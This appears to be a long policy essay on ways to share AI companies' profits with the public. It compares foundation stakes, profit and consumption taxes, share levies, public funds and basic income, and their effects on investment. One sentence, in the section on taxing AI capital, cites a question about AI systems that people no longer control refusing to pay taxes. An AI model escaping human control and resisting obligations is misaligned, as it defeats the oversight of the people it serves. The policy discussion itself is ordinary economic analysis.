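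The old promise still had some value. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, negotiated with OpenAI for almost a year, and Taylor (2025) acknowledges in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company made several changes as a result. The nonprofit received a stake worth $130 billion, which it would hardly have gotten if it had started with no claim. An early promise may therefore be more useful as a bargaining position than as a forecast of what the public will get, though this is only one case.

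### What the foundation does with its stake

The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its safety committee oversees safety throughout OpenAI. But at the time of the restructuring, every foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, and one more was due to leave that board within a year. If the company's interests conflict with humanity's, mostly the same people will have to judge between them.

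At the end of 2025, OpenAI's foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. This $167 billion total makes it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 0.02% of its assets.

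The foundation's spending has risen since. It has promised $25 billion to cure diseases and make society more resilient to AI, though Taylor set no date for spending it. In March 2026 it planned to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, some of it towards that promise (Fortune, 2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Its first life-science grants, worth $100 million, funded work on diseases such as Alzheimer's, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*.

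American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The rule doesn't apply to it because it isn't legally a private foundation. It also has a practical excuse for paying out less, since it received its shares only in October 2025 and nearly all its wealth is in a company that isn't yet listed. That excuse would be weaker after a listing, because the shares would be easier to sell.

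The foundation is already the kind of charitable shareholder Bostrom wanted, and its grants can help people outside the United States, unlike OpenAI's proposed fund for Americans. A treatment for Alzheimer's could help Budi's parents, if they could afford it, without anyone setting up a payment system in Jakarta. But the treatment wouldn't replace Budi's wages, and he has no right to any of the foundation's money.

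## Shares compared with taxes and a basic income

A government can collect a fifth of what AI companies pay their owners by taxing those payments at 20%, without owning any shares.

Suppose Dunmore, which has 100 shares, gives the state 25 new non-voting shares, so that the state owns a fifth of the company. If Dunmore pays out $150,000, the state receives $30,000, Ruth $72,000 and Karim $48,000. Now suppose that Dunmore issues no new shares and the state instead taxes every payment to shareholders at 20%. Ruth receives $90,000 and keeps $72,000 after tax, Karim receives $60,000 and keeps $48,000, and the state again receives $30,000. The shares and the tax also give equal results in a buyback or a sale of the whole company, as long as the tax applies to the full payment and not only to the owner's gain.

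### Where the match breaks down

Most countries tax a company's profit whether or not the company pays it out. If Dunmore keeps its whole $300,000 profit to invest, a 20% profit tax still raises $60,000 that year. The state's shares bring in no cash, but they become more valuable. At a return of 7%, the state's fifth of the retained profit grows to $118,000 in ten years. A government that taxed Dunmore's profits every year and earned the same 7% on the revenue would have about $176,000, because it would also have taxed what the retained money earned.

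As a shareholder, the state would share a company's losses as well as its profits, but a profit tax with no relief for losses would take a share only of the profits. If Dunmore earned $300,000 one year and lost $300,000 the next, such a tax would take $60,000 from owners who had made nothing over the two years. In practice, US law lets companies set past losses against up to 80% of a later year's taxable income. An AI company that has lost billions may therefore owe little profit tax for years after it starts to make money, though its shares are valuable long before that.

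As with universal basic capital, a company can't shed the state's shares by moving abroad. But the shares are tied to that company, so they lose value if a rival takes its customers, whereas a tax office would collect from the rival instead. A one-time stake in today's AI companies would likewise give the state no share in any company that replaced them.

Neither method brings much money to countries that only buy AI. Indonesia could tax a portion of a company's profit in proportion to local sales. Many US states do this, and Garman would allocate shares the same way. If a company earned $50 billion worldwide and made 1% of its sales in Indonesia, a 20% tax on that portion would raise $100 million, or about 35 cents per Indonesian.

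Shares can also carry votes. Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argues that ownership gives companies influence over the government, and that Norway's dependence on its oil companies has held back its climate policy. He would rather tax the companies, for example on their data centres' energy use. But a government that relies on a 20% profit tax also gains 20 cents from each extra dollar of profit, the same as a shareholder with a fifth of the company. An energy tax would give the government a reason to welcome more data centres.

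### Collecting the tax in shares

The economist Dean Baker would use the equivalence to replace the corporate income tax. For a target tax rate of 25%, each company would give the government non-voting shares equal to 25% of the total. The government would then receive the same dividend per share as other shareholders, and the same price per share in a buyback or takeover.

His main argument is that companies could no longer avoid the tax. Suppose Dunmore pays $200,000 a year to its own subsidiary in a tax haven for the right to use Dunmore's name. Its taxable profit falls from $300,000 to $100,000, and a 20% tax raises $20,000 instead of $60,000. This does not work against a state that holds shares, because the subsidiary's money still belongs to Dunmore's shareholders, including the state. Truthout's *An Honest Approach to Simplifying Corporate Income Taxes* makes the same point about profits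 that companies move to Ireland or Bermuda. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, Avi-Yonah (2026) adds that a company could no longer report high profits to investors and none to the tax authorities. He would have companies pay the tax in their existing classes of shares, which would usually carry votes.

Baker is right that managers could cheat the government only by cheating their other shareholders too, but some managers do cheat their shareholders. Suppose Dunmore pays out all its profit and Ruth, who controls it, raises her salary by $100,000. Her dividends fall by $48,000, so before income tax she gains $52,000, of which $32,000 comes from Karim and $20,000 from the state. At a large listed company, pension funds and other big investors would probably object. At a private company controlled by its founder, a state without votes would be about as safe as any other minority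 shareholder.

Baker would also accept a voluntary version, in which companies that handed over shares would no longer file tax returns. Those that refused would be revealing that they expected to pay well below the official rate, so auditors could concentrate on them. In Baker (2017), an earlier version of the plan, private companies could choose between giving shares and paying a higher tax rate. By contrast, the stock levy that inspired Senator Sanders's bill would come on top of the existing corporate tax, as Bearer-Friend explains in GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?*

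Baker wants the government to hold shares, but he opposes a fund that specialises in AI because he thinks the industry is probably in a bubble. He notes that Nvidia was worth about 20% of US economic output at its peak, while Microsoft never reached 6% in the bubble of the late 1990s. He fears that an AI fund would pass even more money to AI billionaires. This is a good objection to a fund that buys its shares, but it is weaker if the fund gets them free.

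A smaller annual levy could cover far more people. In *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock*, Saez and Zucman (2021) propose that companies based in the G20 countries pay 0.2% of their market value each year, in cash or in new shares that the government would resell. The tax would apply to listed companies and to private ones worth more than $1 billion. A company like OpenAI could pay in shares without anyone having to agree on its value, since it would owe 0.2% of its shares whatever their price.

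In 2021 the tax would have raised about $180 billion a year. Saez and Zucman suggest several ways to divide the money. One is by population worldwide, which would have come to roughly $23 per person, including Budi. They calculate that share prices would drop by about 5% when the tax became law, because investors would subtract all the future payments at once. Existing owners would therefore lose about as much as if they had given away 5% of their shares, the percentage OpenAI reportedly offered.

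### Where the income goes in Growiec's model

Whether a tax or a stake keeps paying depends on which assets earn the income. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, producing anything takes both physical capital, such as buildings, machines, chips and robots, and thinking work, which people or AI can do. Neither is much use without the other, so whichever is scarce earns most of the income.

They consider three stages of automation. While AI is only a tool, human thinking remains scarce, so they expect workers to keep a stable share of income. In the second stage, AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, and workers move into the tasks that still need them. AI's share of income may rise for longer, but it eventually shrinks towards zero again, and wages recover their share. In the last stage, transformative AI can do every essential task. Its software can be copied onto any available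 chip, so chips and robots become what is scarce.

An example with invented numbers and a simple version of their formula illustrates the last stage. Output is 2KS/(K + S), where K is the amount of physical capital and S is the total amount of thinking work done by humans and AI. If each unit of capital or thinking work earns what one more unit would add to output, physical capital receives S/(K + S) of the income. Throughout the example, K is 100 and people do 100 units of thinking work.

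| Thinking work done by AI | Output | Owners of chips, robots and other machines | Owners of AI software | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 300 | 160 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 800 | 180 | 90% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| 9,800 | 198 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |

AI software's part of income rises at first, then falls because AI becomes so plentiful that an extra unit adds almost nothing. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect a token tax to become less important. This tax would take a percentage of what AI companies charge for tokens, the pieces of text or other data that a model processes and produces. In the table, a 50% tax on the income of AI software would raise 7.5% of all income in the second row but only 0.5% in the last. The income covered by a tax on chips and robots would not shrink in this way.

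The result depends on thinking work growing faster than physical capital. If the stock of chips and robots also grew 99-fold, the owners of machines would receive 50% in the last row, the owners of AI software 49.5% and workers 0.5%. A token tax would then remain useful. Growiec and colleagues themselves assume that thinking work and physical capital grow at the same rate in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with physical capital taking all the income. It is safer to predict that workers' share of income will fall, since it becomes tiny in either case. But with 99 times as many machines, total wages would return to their original 50 units, in an economy of 9,900.

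### Taxing income or sharing capital

Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of relative incomes. A person's relative income, x, is their income divided by the average. The variance is the average squared distance of x from 1, so it is zero if everyone receives the same income.

If a government taxes all income at rate t and returns the money in equal amounts, the average stays the same and each relative income x becomes (1 − t)x + t. This multiplies each relative income's distance from 1 by 1 − t, and so multiplies the variance by (1 − t)². In the village where one woman receives 82% of the income and her nine neighbours 2% each, the relative incomes are 8.2 and 0.2, and the variance is 5.76. A 50% tax changes the relative incomes to 4.6 and 0.6 and cuts the variance to a quarter, 1.44.

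Sharing capital has the same effect once all income comes from capital. If everyone has an equal claim on a fraction t of it and the rest stays with its present owners, a person who had x times the average income now has (1 − t)x + t times the average. The formula is the same, so the variance is again multiplied by (1 − t)². While people still earn wages, the two policies usually differ, because sharing capital doesn't reduce differences in pay.

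These calculations assume that neither policy changes how much people work or save, or how much income they hide. Growiec and colleagues suspect that owners would have more reason to evade taxes and lobby for low payments under a tax-funded basic income than under universal basic capital, where everyone already holds some of the assets.

They also claim that a universal basic income doesn't change inequality by itself, and that only the way a government pays for it matters. This is wrong by their own measure. Suppose the village's total income is 100 and an outside donor gives each of the ten villagers 10. The rich woman then has 92 and each neighbour 12, out of a total of 200. The gap between them is still 80, but their relative incomes are 4.6 and 0.6, the same as after the 50% tax, and the variance of relative incomes has fallen by three quarters. The Gini coefficient halves, from 0.72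 to 0.36.

Their practical advice is better than the claim. Few countries have an outside donor, and if the village charged everyone 10 to pay everyone 10, nothing would change. But a country does have an outside source of money if it collects from foreign AI companies or receives part of a worldwide levy.

### Taxes on chips, robots and tokens

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, group proposed AI taxes by what they tax. A compute tax on chips and a robot tax are both taxes on equipment, so while human labour still matters they would mainly discourage useful investment. Taxes on AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a chatbot subscription or a cleaning robot's visit, work like a sales tax. Countries with a value-added tax could use it to collect these taxes and exempt businesses. Dunmore would then pay no tax on its AI bookkeeping agents, but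 a student would pay tax on a tutoring app.

The two papers therefore disagree about token taxes mostly on timing. Korinek and Lockwood find them suitable as a consumption tax while labour declines, and Growiec and colleagues expect them to yield little at the end of that decline. A tax on local sales also suits countries like Indonesia because it doesn't depend on where the AI company is based or reports its profits, though the country's own residents would bear much of the cost.

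Governments could also tax energy and land, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income. Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan by Larsen and colleagues to auction a limited number of permits for building chips and robots and give the revenue to citizens. Permit buyers would pay before construction, which makes the charge harder to evade than a later tax on profits.

### Building up a stake before the boom

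Korinek and Lockwood point out that governments now raise much of their money from wages, so if AI reduced labour's share of income, revenue would shrink just as more people needed help. In their model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a fraction of output, is L/(1 + εL), where L is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output at a labour share of 60%, and 18% at a labour share of 20%. Taxes in the United States now raise about 25% of output, so a wage tax could not replace them at the lower labour share.

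They recommend moving to taxes on consumption, which reach the owners of capital when they spend. A 25% consumption tax would cost Ruth as much as giving away a free 20% stake. Her $1.8 million in shares would buy goods worth $1.44 million before tax, which is what her holding was worth after Dunmore gave away a fifth of the company. Unlike the stake, the tax applies to wages and every other kind of wealth. A rate of about 37.5% would raise as much as all current US taxes combined.

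Consumption taxes would fail if AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvested nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly, taking some each year and leaving the rest to grow. The best yearly tax is about 4% of the capital in their simplest case but 11% under other plausible assumptions, so the 4% figure is only a rough guide. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems that people no longer controlled would agree to pay the tax.

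Shares are best bought in the preparatory period, because a fund that waits until an AI boom is obvious will pay more for them. Korinek and Lockwood value public funds and universal basic capital as insurance against uncertainty about how far AI will advance. Like Sari's shares, both would pay most in a boom, when wage taxes would raise less.

A profit tax gives the host country much of the same insurance as shares without the country having to buy anything, since tax revenue also rises with AI profits. The case for shares is stronger in countries like Indonesia, which can't tax most of the AI companies' profit.

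### Trammell and Patel on taxing capital

A single transfer of shares may not keep ownership equal for long. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that after full automation, wealth will become concentrated among the people who start richest, save the most and have access to the best investments. In the past, this concentration was limited because more capital made workers scarcer and raised their wages, but AI would remove that limit.

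Their argument applies to public funds too. Suppose a fund owns half of all capital, and all capital earns 7% a year. Each year the fund pays citizens 4% of its value, which they spend, while private owners reinvest all their returns. After 30 years the fund owns 24% of all capital. It could avoid this by reinvesting more, but then it would pay citizens less.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be worldwide because owners can put their new investments in whichever country taxes them least. They estimate that with a 5% return, a low-tax country would take around a decade to accumulate twice as much capital as a high-tax country that started out equally rich. If AI raised the return to 100%, this would take less than a year. They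 admit that agreement between countries may become harder, since the country that attracts the most capital could soon be too powerful for the others to punish.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that such a tax would hurt workers while they still have jobs. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 20% tax means a new machine must earn 5% before tax. Companies then build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. A worldwide tax wouldn't solve this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

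Albrecht also doubts that labour's share of income will ever fall to zero. If chips lose 30% of their value a year because better ones appear, and savers want a 3% return on top of that, investment keeps growing only if each new chip earns more than 33% a year, however many chips already exist. Otherwise investment stops growing and labour keeps some share of income, even if capital takes 70% or 80%.

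His objection about wages is strong for the next decade or two but weak for an economy that no longer needs workers, the kind Trammell and Patel describe. They also conceded in a later note that a flat consumption tax, paid back equally, could spread income in such an economy without discouraging saving. It would still let a few people end up owning everything. They want to tax capital partly because ownership brings power, which a monthly payment doesn't give people. Weinzierl instead defends capital taxes because he thinks they help people accept the economic system as fair, which may be worth some lost growth.

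### What basic income trials have found

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person. According to Growiec and colleagues, trials have generally found small effects on work and improvements in well-being. In a German trial they cite, about 100 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years and worked roughly as many hours as the comparison group. In the United States, OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly paid every adult in some villages about $22 a month. After two years they worked as much as before, but many had moved from paid jobs into their own businesses.

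These trials tested the payments without the taxes that would have to fund them. Donors or governments provided the money from outside, so nobody in the Kenyan villages paid more tax. A national scheme has to raise the money within the country. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government now spends. Many households would get back roughly what they paid in extra tax, so the net cost would be lower. A fund with a 4% payout would need $102 trillion to make the same payments.

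A basic income can therefore pay much more at the start than a new fund, but the amount stays fixed unless a law raises it. If the economy grew by 10% a year, a payment that started at 10% of average income would be worth only 1.5% of average income after 20 years. Growiec and colleagues would link the payment to income from capital, so that it grew as a dividend does.

Weinzierl suspects that a large basic income would do little to help people who had lost their careers. He would rather subsidise work, including meaningful work that the market doesn't currently pay for. Korinek and Lockwood think that making support conditional on work is worthwhile only if work has benefits, such as daily structure or social contact, that people overlook when deciding whether to work. Tanya might well benefit from a subsidised job, but if AI agents could do it better, she might also feel that the government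 had invented it to keep her busy.

A government could pay for a basic income with a profit tax. It could also use a public fund, as the Marshall Islands began to do in late 2025 with payments of about $200 a quarter.

| | Who is covered | When the money arrives | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open purchase | Anyone with savings and access to a broker, like Sari | When the company pays a dividend or the owner sells | The buyer |
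| Public fund | Usually the citizens of one country | Yearly, but in small amounts until the fund has grown | Citizens, through lower payouts, and taxpayers if the state bought the shares |
| Individual capital | Everyone who receives an account, usually citizens | When dividends arrive, or years later if the account is locked | Each holder |
| Profit tax | Whoever benefits from the taxing country's budget | Once companies report taxable profits | The treasury, and people who rely on its spending |
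| Basic income | Every resident of the country that pays it | As soon as the law takes effect, in full | Taxpayers, or recipients if the government cuts the payment |

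## Effects on investment and innovation

Every scheme for sharing AI profits depends on people investing in AI first, and some schemes give them less reason to invest. Suppose Ines and her partners want to train an AI model that designs new materials. It will cost them $120 million, including what they could have earned from an equally risky investment elsewhere. Their company has a 10% chance of ending up worth $2 billion and a 90% chance of ending up worthless, so its expected value is $200 million. On average they would gain $80 million, so they go ahead.

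| In $ million | Founders pay | Founders can expect to end up with | Founders' expected gain | Public's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public stake | 120 | 200 | 80 | 0 |
| The public buys half at the market price | 120 | 200, half of it in cash | 80 | 0 |
| The founders donate 5% | 120 | 190 | 70 | 10 |
| The state takes half if the company succeeds | 120 | 100 | −20 | 0, because nobody builds it |
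| The state takes half and pays half the cost | 60 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

A purchase at the market price costs the founders nothing. If the company succeeds, they receive $1 billion in cash for half of their shares and keep the other half. Opening the market to more buyers could increase investment, because companies that can sell shares to more people may be able to offer lower returns. A 5% donation costs the founders $10 million on average, which is too little to deter them from building the company.

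Under the 50% levy, the state takes $1 billion in the one case out of ten where the company succeeds, but bears none of the founders' $120 million loss in the other nine. The founders' expected return is $100 million, which is less than the project's cost, so they abandon it and the state collects nothing. The highest levy they would accept is 40%, which leaves them an expected return of exactly $120 million. More generally, a 50% levy stops every project with an expected value of less than twice its cost.

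If the state also pays half the cost, the founders go ahead. In principle, this works for any share below 100%, because the state reduces the founders' costs and rewards by the same proportion. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says it is an advantage of his bill that the government wouldn't share any losses, but that is why Ines gives up.

### Why a levy is hard to promise only once

Now suppose the government unexpectedly takes half of Ines's company after it has succeeded. She and her partners lose $1 billion. But they have already spent their money and trained the model, so the government gets its stake without losing the innovation. This is the main economic argument for taking shares in existing companies.

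The levy on Ines does its damage by making other people expect one too. Omar is planning a venture exactly like hers, with an expected value of $200 million, and worries that the government will also impose a levy on him. He will still go ahead if he thinks the chance of that is below 80%. But if his venture had an expected value of $130 million, a chance of about 15% would be enough to stop him.

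The government could promise that it will never repeat the levy. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain why people would doubt such a promise. The best policy to announce before people invest may no longer be the best policy after they have invested, a problem economists call time inconsistency. One of their examples is the patent. A government that wants inventions should promise inventors a temporary monopoly. But once an invention exists, the research is already done, and cancelling the patent would make the product cheaper. Inventors who expect the government to cancel their patents won't do the research.

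This can happen even if the government is honest and far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott assume that its goals stay the same and that it takes the whole future into account. Omar can see that every argument for taking half of Ines's company would apply equally to his.

Governments usually honour patents, partly to encourage future inventions. That motive could be weaker with AGI. If a government believed that one company had built a system able to invent everything else, it might not care much about deterring future investors.

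Keen (2013) says in the IMF's *Once And For All* that a one-off levy on wealth would leave investment unchanged only if nobody expected it and everybody was certain that the government wouldn't repeat it. Neither is realistic in a democracy, which has to debate a tax before adopting it. Keen adds that investors would start to fear other surprises too, since a government willing to seize assets might also stop companies from deducting the cost of past investments.

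Governments have tried capital levies before, often to pay off war debts. In *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, Eichengreen (1989) found that owners fight these levies and use the resulting delay to move their money abroad. He counts only cases like Japan after the Second World War as successes, where the levy did less harm to the reputation of later governments because an outside power imposed it. According to *One-off wealth taxes* (O'Donovan, 2021), the IMF concluded from Eichengreen's survey that the levies' failure to pay off much debt was more notable than any loss of credibility.

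So few of these levies raised money that their history is weak evidence on whether one that does will deter later investors. The historical record is also incomplete. O'Donovan set out to fill gaps in the older surveys, and *Taxing Wealth Enrichment*, a 2026 study of France's 1945 levy, notes that few reviews of the post-war levies exist.

In 1952 West Germany imposed a levy of half the value of what people had owned in June 1948, above an allowance, to compensate those who had lost property through the war. Owners could pay in instalments over nearly thirty years, and investment still boomed. Because the levy covered only wealth from 1948, building a factory in 1953 didn't add to what its owner owed. Germans could also believe that the government wouldn't repeat the levy, since the reason for it was a lost war. By contrast, AI companies may go on making large profits for decades, and each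 year's profits would be a reason for another levy.

### New companies and new shares under the Sanders bill

The U.S. Senate summary of the Sanders bill calls the levy a "one-time" tax. That is roughly true for a company like Anthropic, which has already made much of its investment. But a founder starting out today would know in advance that the company would lose half its stock once its yearly AI sales passed $200 million.

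Suppose investors value companies like Ines's at five times their yearly sales. Her company would need $400 million in yearly sales to be worth $2 billion, which is well above the threshold, and the founders would keep $1 billion. If they kept sales just below the threshold, at $199 million, the company would be worth $995 million, so they would have almost as much money with half the sales. Either way, a one-in-ten chance of about $1 billion is worth about $100 million, which doesn't justify spending $120 million.

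For companies that had already paid, the levy on later share issues would make the source of funding for new projects matter. If one of them spends $120 million of its own cash on Ines's project, the public fund owns half of that cash and half of the result, so the private owners effectively pay $60 million for something worth $100 million to them. This is the same as cost-sharing, and they go ahead. Borrowing has a similar effect.

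If the company sells new shares to raise the $120 million, it must also give the fund an equal number free. The investors and the fund then receive shares worth $240 million in total, for a project that adds only $200 million to the company's value. The existing shares lose $40 million in value, and the private owners bear half of that loss, so they would vote against the project.

The levy would do the least harm to companies that can invest out of their own profits, such as Alphabet, and the most to companies that depend on new shareholders. When Anthropic raised $93.5 billion in November 2026, the levy would have required it to give the fund shares worth the same amount at the offer price. The U.S. Senate bill also counts shares that employees receive under agreements made before the law, so companies couldn't protect existing pay packages.

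The yearly payment to citizens could reduce investment further. Sanders's 5% payment is about ten times what technology companies normally pay in dividends, as Cameron points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026). A company could ordinarily pay a large dividend and then sell new shares to replace the cash, but under the bill those sales would trigger the levy again.

So far, investors don't seem very worried. They bought Anthropic's shares five months after Sanders introduced the bill, when it was public knowledge that both he and President Trump wanted the government to own part of the industry. They probably thought a levy of half the stock was unlikely to pass, so their behaviour doesn't show how they would react if one did.

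### Making Bostrom's pledges believable

Bostrom's model of open global investment depends on investors trusting governments not to seize AGI Corp, the model's hypothetical AI developer. A government can easily make that pledge while the company needs money, but the pledge matters only after the company has succeeded, when seizing it would bring in the most. Foreign shareholders have an extra reason for doubt because they can't vote against politicians who break the pledge.

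Congress can also drop a long-term financial plan quickly. According to the Hoover Institution, the 1935 Social Security Act was meant to build up a large reserve for pensions, but Congress largely abandoned that plan within four years. That was a change in how the government managed its own money, not a seizure.

The physical safeguards Bostrom proposes, such as placing data centres abroad, address time inconsistency more directly than the pledges he proposes, because they reduce what the US government would gain by breaking its word. Investors then rely less on the good intentions of whoever is president.

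Bostrom does not say how high a tax must be to count as confiscatory, and Ines's venture suggests that no single rate marks the threshold. She would abandon the project at 41% if the state ignored her costs, but she could accept 70% if the state paid 70% of them. Promising to let companies deduct investments immediately and to refund the tax value of their losses might therefore reassure investors more than promising to keep the rate low.

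### Taking profits that investors didn't need

A normal return is the smallest return that would persuade people to invest, given the risk. Anything above it is economic rent. Ines's $120 million includes a normal return, so the other $80 million of her venture's expected value is rent. If AI companies earn large rents, governments can take part of them without losing investment. If her venture had had an expected value of $600 million, a 50% levy would have left the founders with $300 million, and they would have gone ahead.

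Growiec and colleagues expect the AI industry to tend towards natural monopolies, which could make AI rents large. But they think AI companies are currently keeping prices low to grow. The resulting losses are part of the investment, and some of the later profit compensates for them.

Looking only at successful companies can make rents seem larger than they are. Ten ventures like Ines's would cost $1.2 billion in total, and on average one would succeed and be worth $2 billion. After subtracting the cost of all ten, the rent is $800 million, or 40% of the successful company's value. Subtracting only that company's own $120 million cost would give $1.88 billion, or 94%. The 1,500-fold rise in Anthropic's valuation is misleading in the same way, because most of the AI start-ups that early investors could have chosen instead did much worse.

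Competition for a single large prize can also use up the rents. Suppose exactly one competitor will win $2 billion, all have an equal chance, and each must spend $120 million to take part. Entering is worthwhile with up to 16 competitors, who together spend $1.92 billion, nearly the whole prize. A 50% levy would reduce the number to eight, but one of them would still win. In a race like this, a levy could halve investment with little loss to the public, as long as eight competitors produced the technology about as fast as 16.

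### How much of an innovation's value its inventors keep

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how the gains from innovation were divided in the United States between 1948 and 2001. If innovators keep much of the gain, profit margins should rise when productivity grows faster. From this relationship, he calculated that innovators at first keep about 7% of what an innovation saves. He assumed that competitors erode that share by about 20% a year. Over an innovation's life, he estimated, innovators keep about 2.2% of its value to society, and most of the rest goes to customers through lower prices. Other assumptions gave estimates between 1.3% and 3.3%.

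Nordhaus's 2.2% estimate includes only profits above a normal return, so innovators' total income from their work is higher. The estimate is also rough. Profits and productivity both rise and fall with the business cycle, and when Nordhaus tried to track year-to-year changes, the results made no sense.

The finding weakens the case for taking rents because it suggests that innovators outside a few industries earn little rent. It also means that the public loses much more than the founders when an innovation is cancelled. If Ines's expected gain of $80 million were 2.2% of the total benefit, everyone else could expect to gain about $3.6 billion from her model. A levy meant to raise $100 million would eliminate that gain, unless somebody else soon built a similar model.

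Nordhaus's figure may be too low for AI if a few companies come to dominate the market. Still, he warned that investors had assumed this before. The value of internet and computer companies rose by nearly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He estimated that faster technical progress would have justified an increase of about $410 billion if innovators kept 7% of the gains. He argued that competitors catch up quickly because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. AI developers face similar pressure from cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. If AI turns out like earlier technologies, customers everywhere will get most of the benefit, and a public stake in the developers will be worth less than today's share prices suggest.

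### Norway pays part of the cost

Norway has taxed oil companies' profits at 78% for decades, and they continue to invest there. Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system* explains how the tax works. Companies pay the ordinary 22% profit tax, then a special tax of 71.8% on what remains, for a total of 78%. Since 2022, they have deducted the whole cost of an investment at once when calculating the special tax. If this produces a loss, the state pays them 71.8% of it the following year.

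Under the special tax alone, Ines would spend $120 million and get $86 million back, so the venture would cost her about $34 million. She would keep 28.2% of its value, or $56 million on average, so she would go ahead. The state would gain about $57 million on average. Without the refund, she would pay the full $120 million for the same $56 million, and nobody would build the model.

Quick refunds matter because companies don't fully trust deductions that are years away. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Proposed amendment to the petroleum taxation system* (2021) notes that several companies said they required a high return when valuing future deductions. A refund the next year leaves less room for disagreement, and Ines has to risk less on the state's good faith. The state could still raise its rate after she succeeded. Norway's best reassurance is its record. Wood Mackenzie's *Norway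 upstream fiscal summary* reports that the 78% rate has not changed since 1992.

That record doesn't prove that the tax has no effect on investment, since we can't observe the same oil fields under a lower tax. In 2020, when oil prices collapsed, parliament temporarily allowed even larger deductions because it feared that companies would postpone projects.

Refunds can look like subsidies to companies that lose money. The Norwegian government responded that a refund now has about the same present value as a later deduction with interest. Similar refunds for AI companies would help newcomers most. Alphabet can already deduct the cost of an AI project from its advertising profits, while Ines has no other profits and would otherwise have to wait for a deduction.

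The Norwegian state also shares costs through its direct stakes in oil and gas fields, where it pays its portion of the investment and receives the same portion of the income. Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* gives the expected net income from these stakes as 239 billion kroner in 2025, or about $25 billion.

The principle of sharing costs would work for AI, but the 78% rate might not, because AI companies, unlike oil fields, can leave the country. Cost-sharing would also be expensive. A state that wanted half the results of Anthropic's $900 billion in spending commitments would have to contribute $450 billion, with no guarantee of getting it back. It would also have to check that companies weren't charging it for personal luxuries or for chips they used in other businesses.

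### What taxes do to inventors

In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021) followed everyone who had patented in the United States since 1920 and compared inventors and states before and after tax changes. A state might raise taxes because its economy is already in trouble, so they also isolated the part of each change that came from federal tax law, which a single state's economy is unlikely to have caused.

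The results are elasticities, which measure how strongly the number of patents responds to the share of income left after tax. If a tax on companies rises from 20% to 28%, that share falls from 80% to 72%, a drop of one tenth. For inventors who work for companies, the elasticity is 0.49, so each would produce about 5% fewer patents. The average quality of the patents, measured by how often later patents cite them, doesn't change much.

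The number of patents in a whole state falls more, by roughly 13% to 28% for the same tax rise. Most of this drop comes from inventors moving to other states, so the country loses much less. The state figures are relevant to a small country that taxes AI when other countries don't, while the figure for individual inventors is a better guide for a large country that few inventors leave.

A levy of half the stock would cut what owners keep by 50%. With an elasticity of 0.49, that implies 29% fewer patents per inventor. This is only a rough guess, because few taxes in the study changed that much and patents are a poor measure of progress in AI. It also assumes that the levy would affect companies as a profit tax does. Akcigit and colleagues note that a profit tax shouldn't affect how much a company spends on innovation if it can deduct all the costs. This matches the result for Ines when the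 state shares her costs.

Foreign AI researchers would probably be much more likely to leave than American ones. Two of the same economists, Akcigit and Stantcheva, had earlier studied top inventors in several countries with Baslandze. They found that when take-home income fell by 10%, a country lost about 10% of its foreign top inventors but only 0.3% of its own. American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so a levy that reduced the value of the companies' shares could lead some of these researchers to join competitors in other countries.

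### What happens when the state is a shareholder

A public stake could also change how well a company performs. Boardman and Vining (1989), in *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments*, compared the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States and found that state-owned companies were less profitable and less efficient than similar private ones. Companies with mixed ownership did no better than fully state-owned ones, and were often less profitable. However, governments had taken over some of these companies because they were failing, and statistical controls may not fully correct for that.

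Sovereign wealth funds are closer to a public AI fund. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) examined 1,018 of their purchases of shares in listed companies between 1980 and 2012. Share prices rose when a fund announced an investment, but by less than when a comparable private investor did. The difference was larger when the fund took a seat on the board, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. The companies' sales growth and return on assets fell in the three years after the investment.

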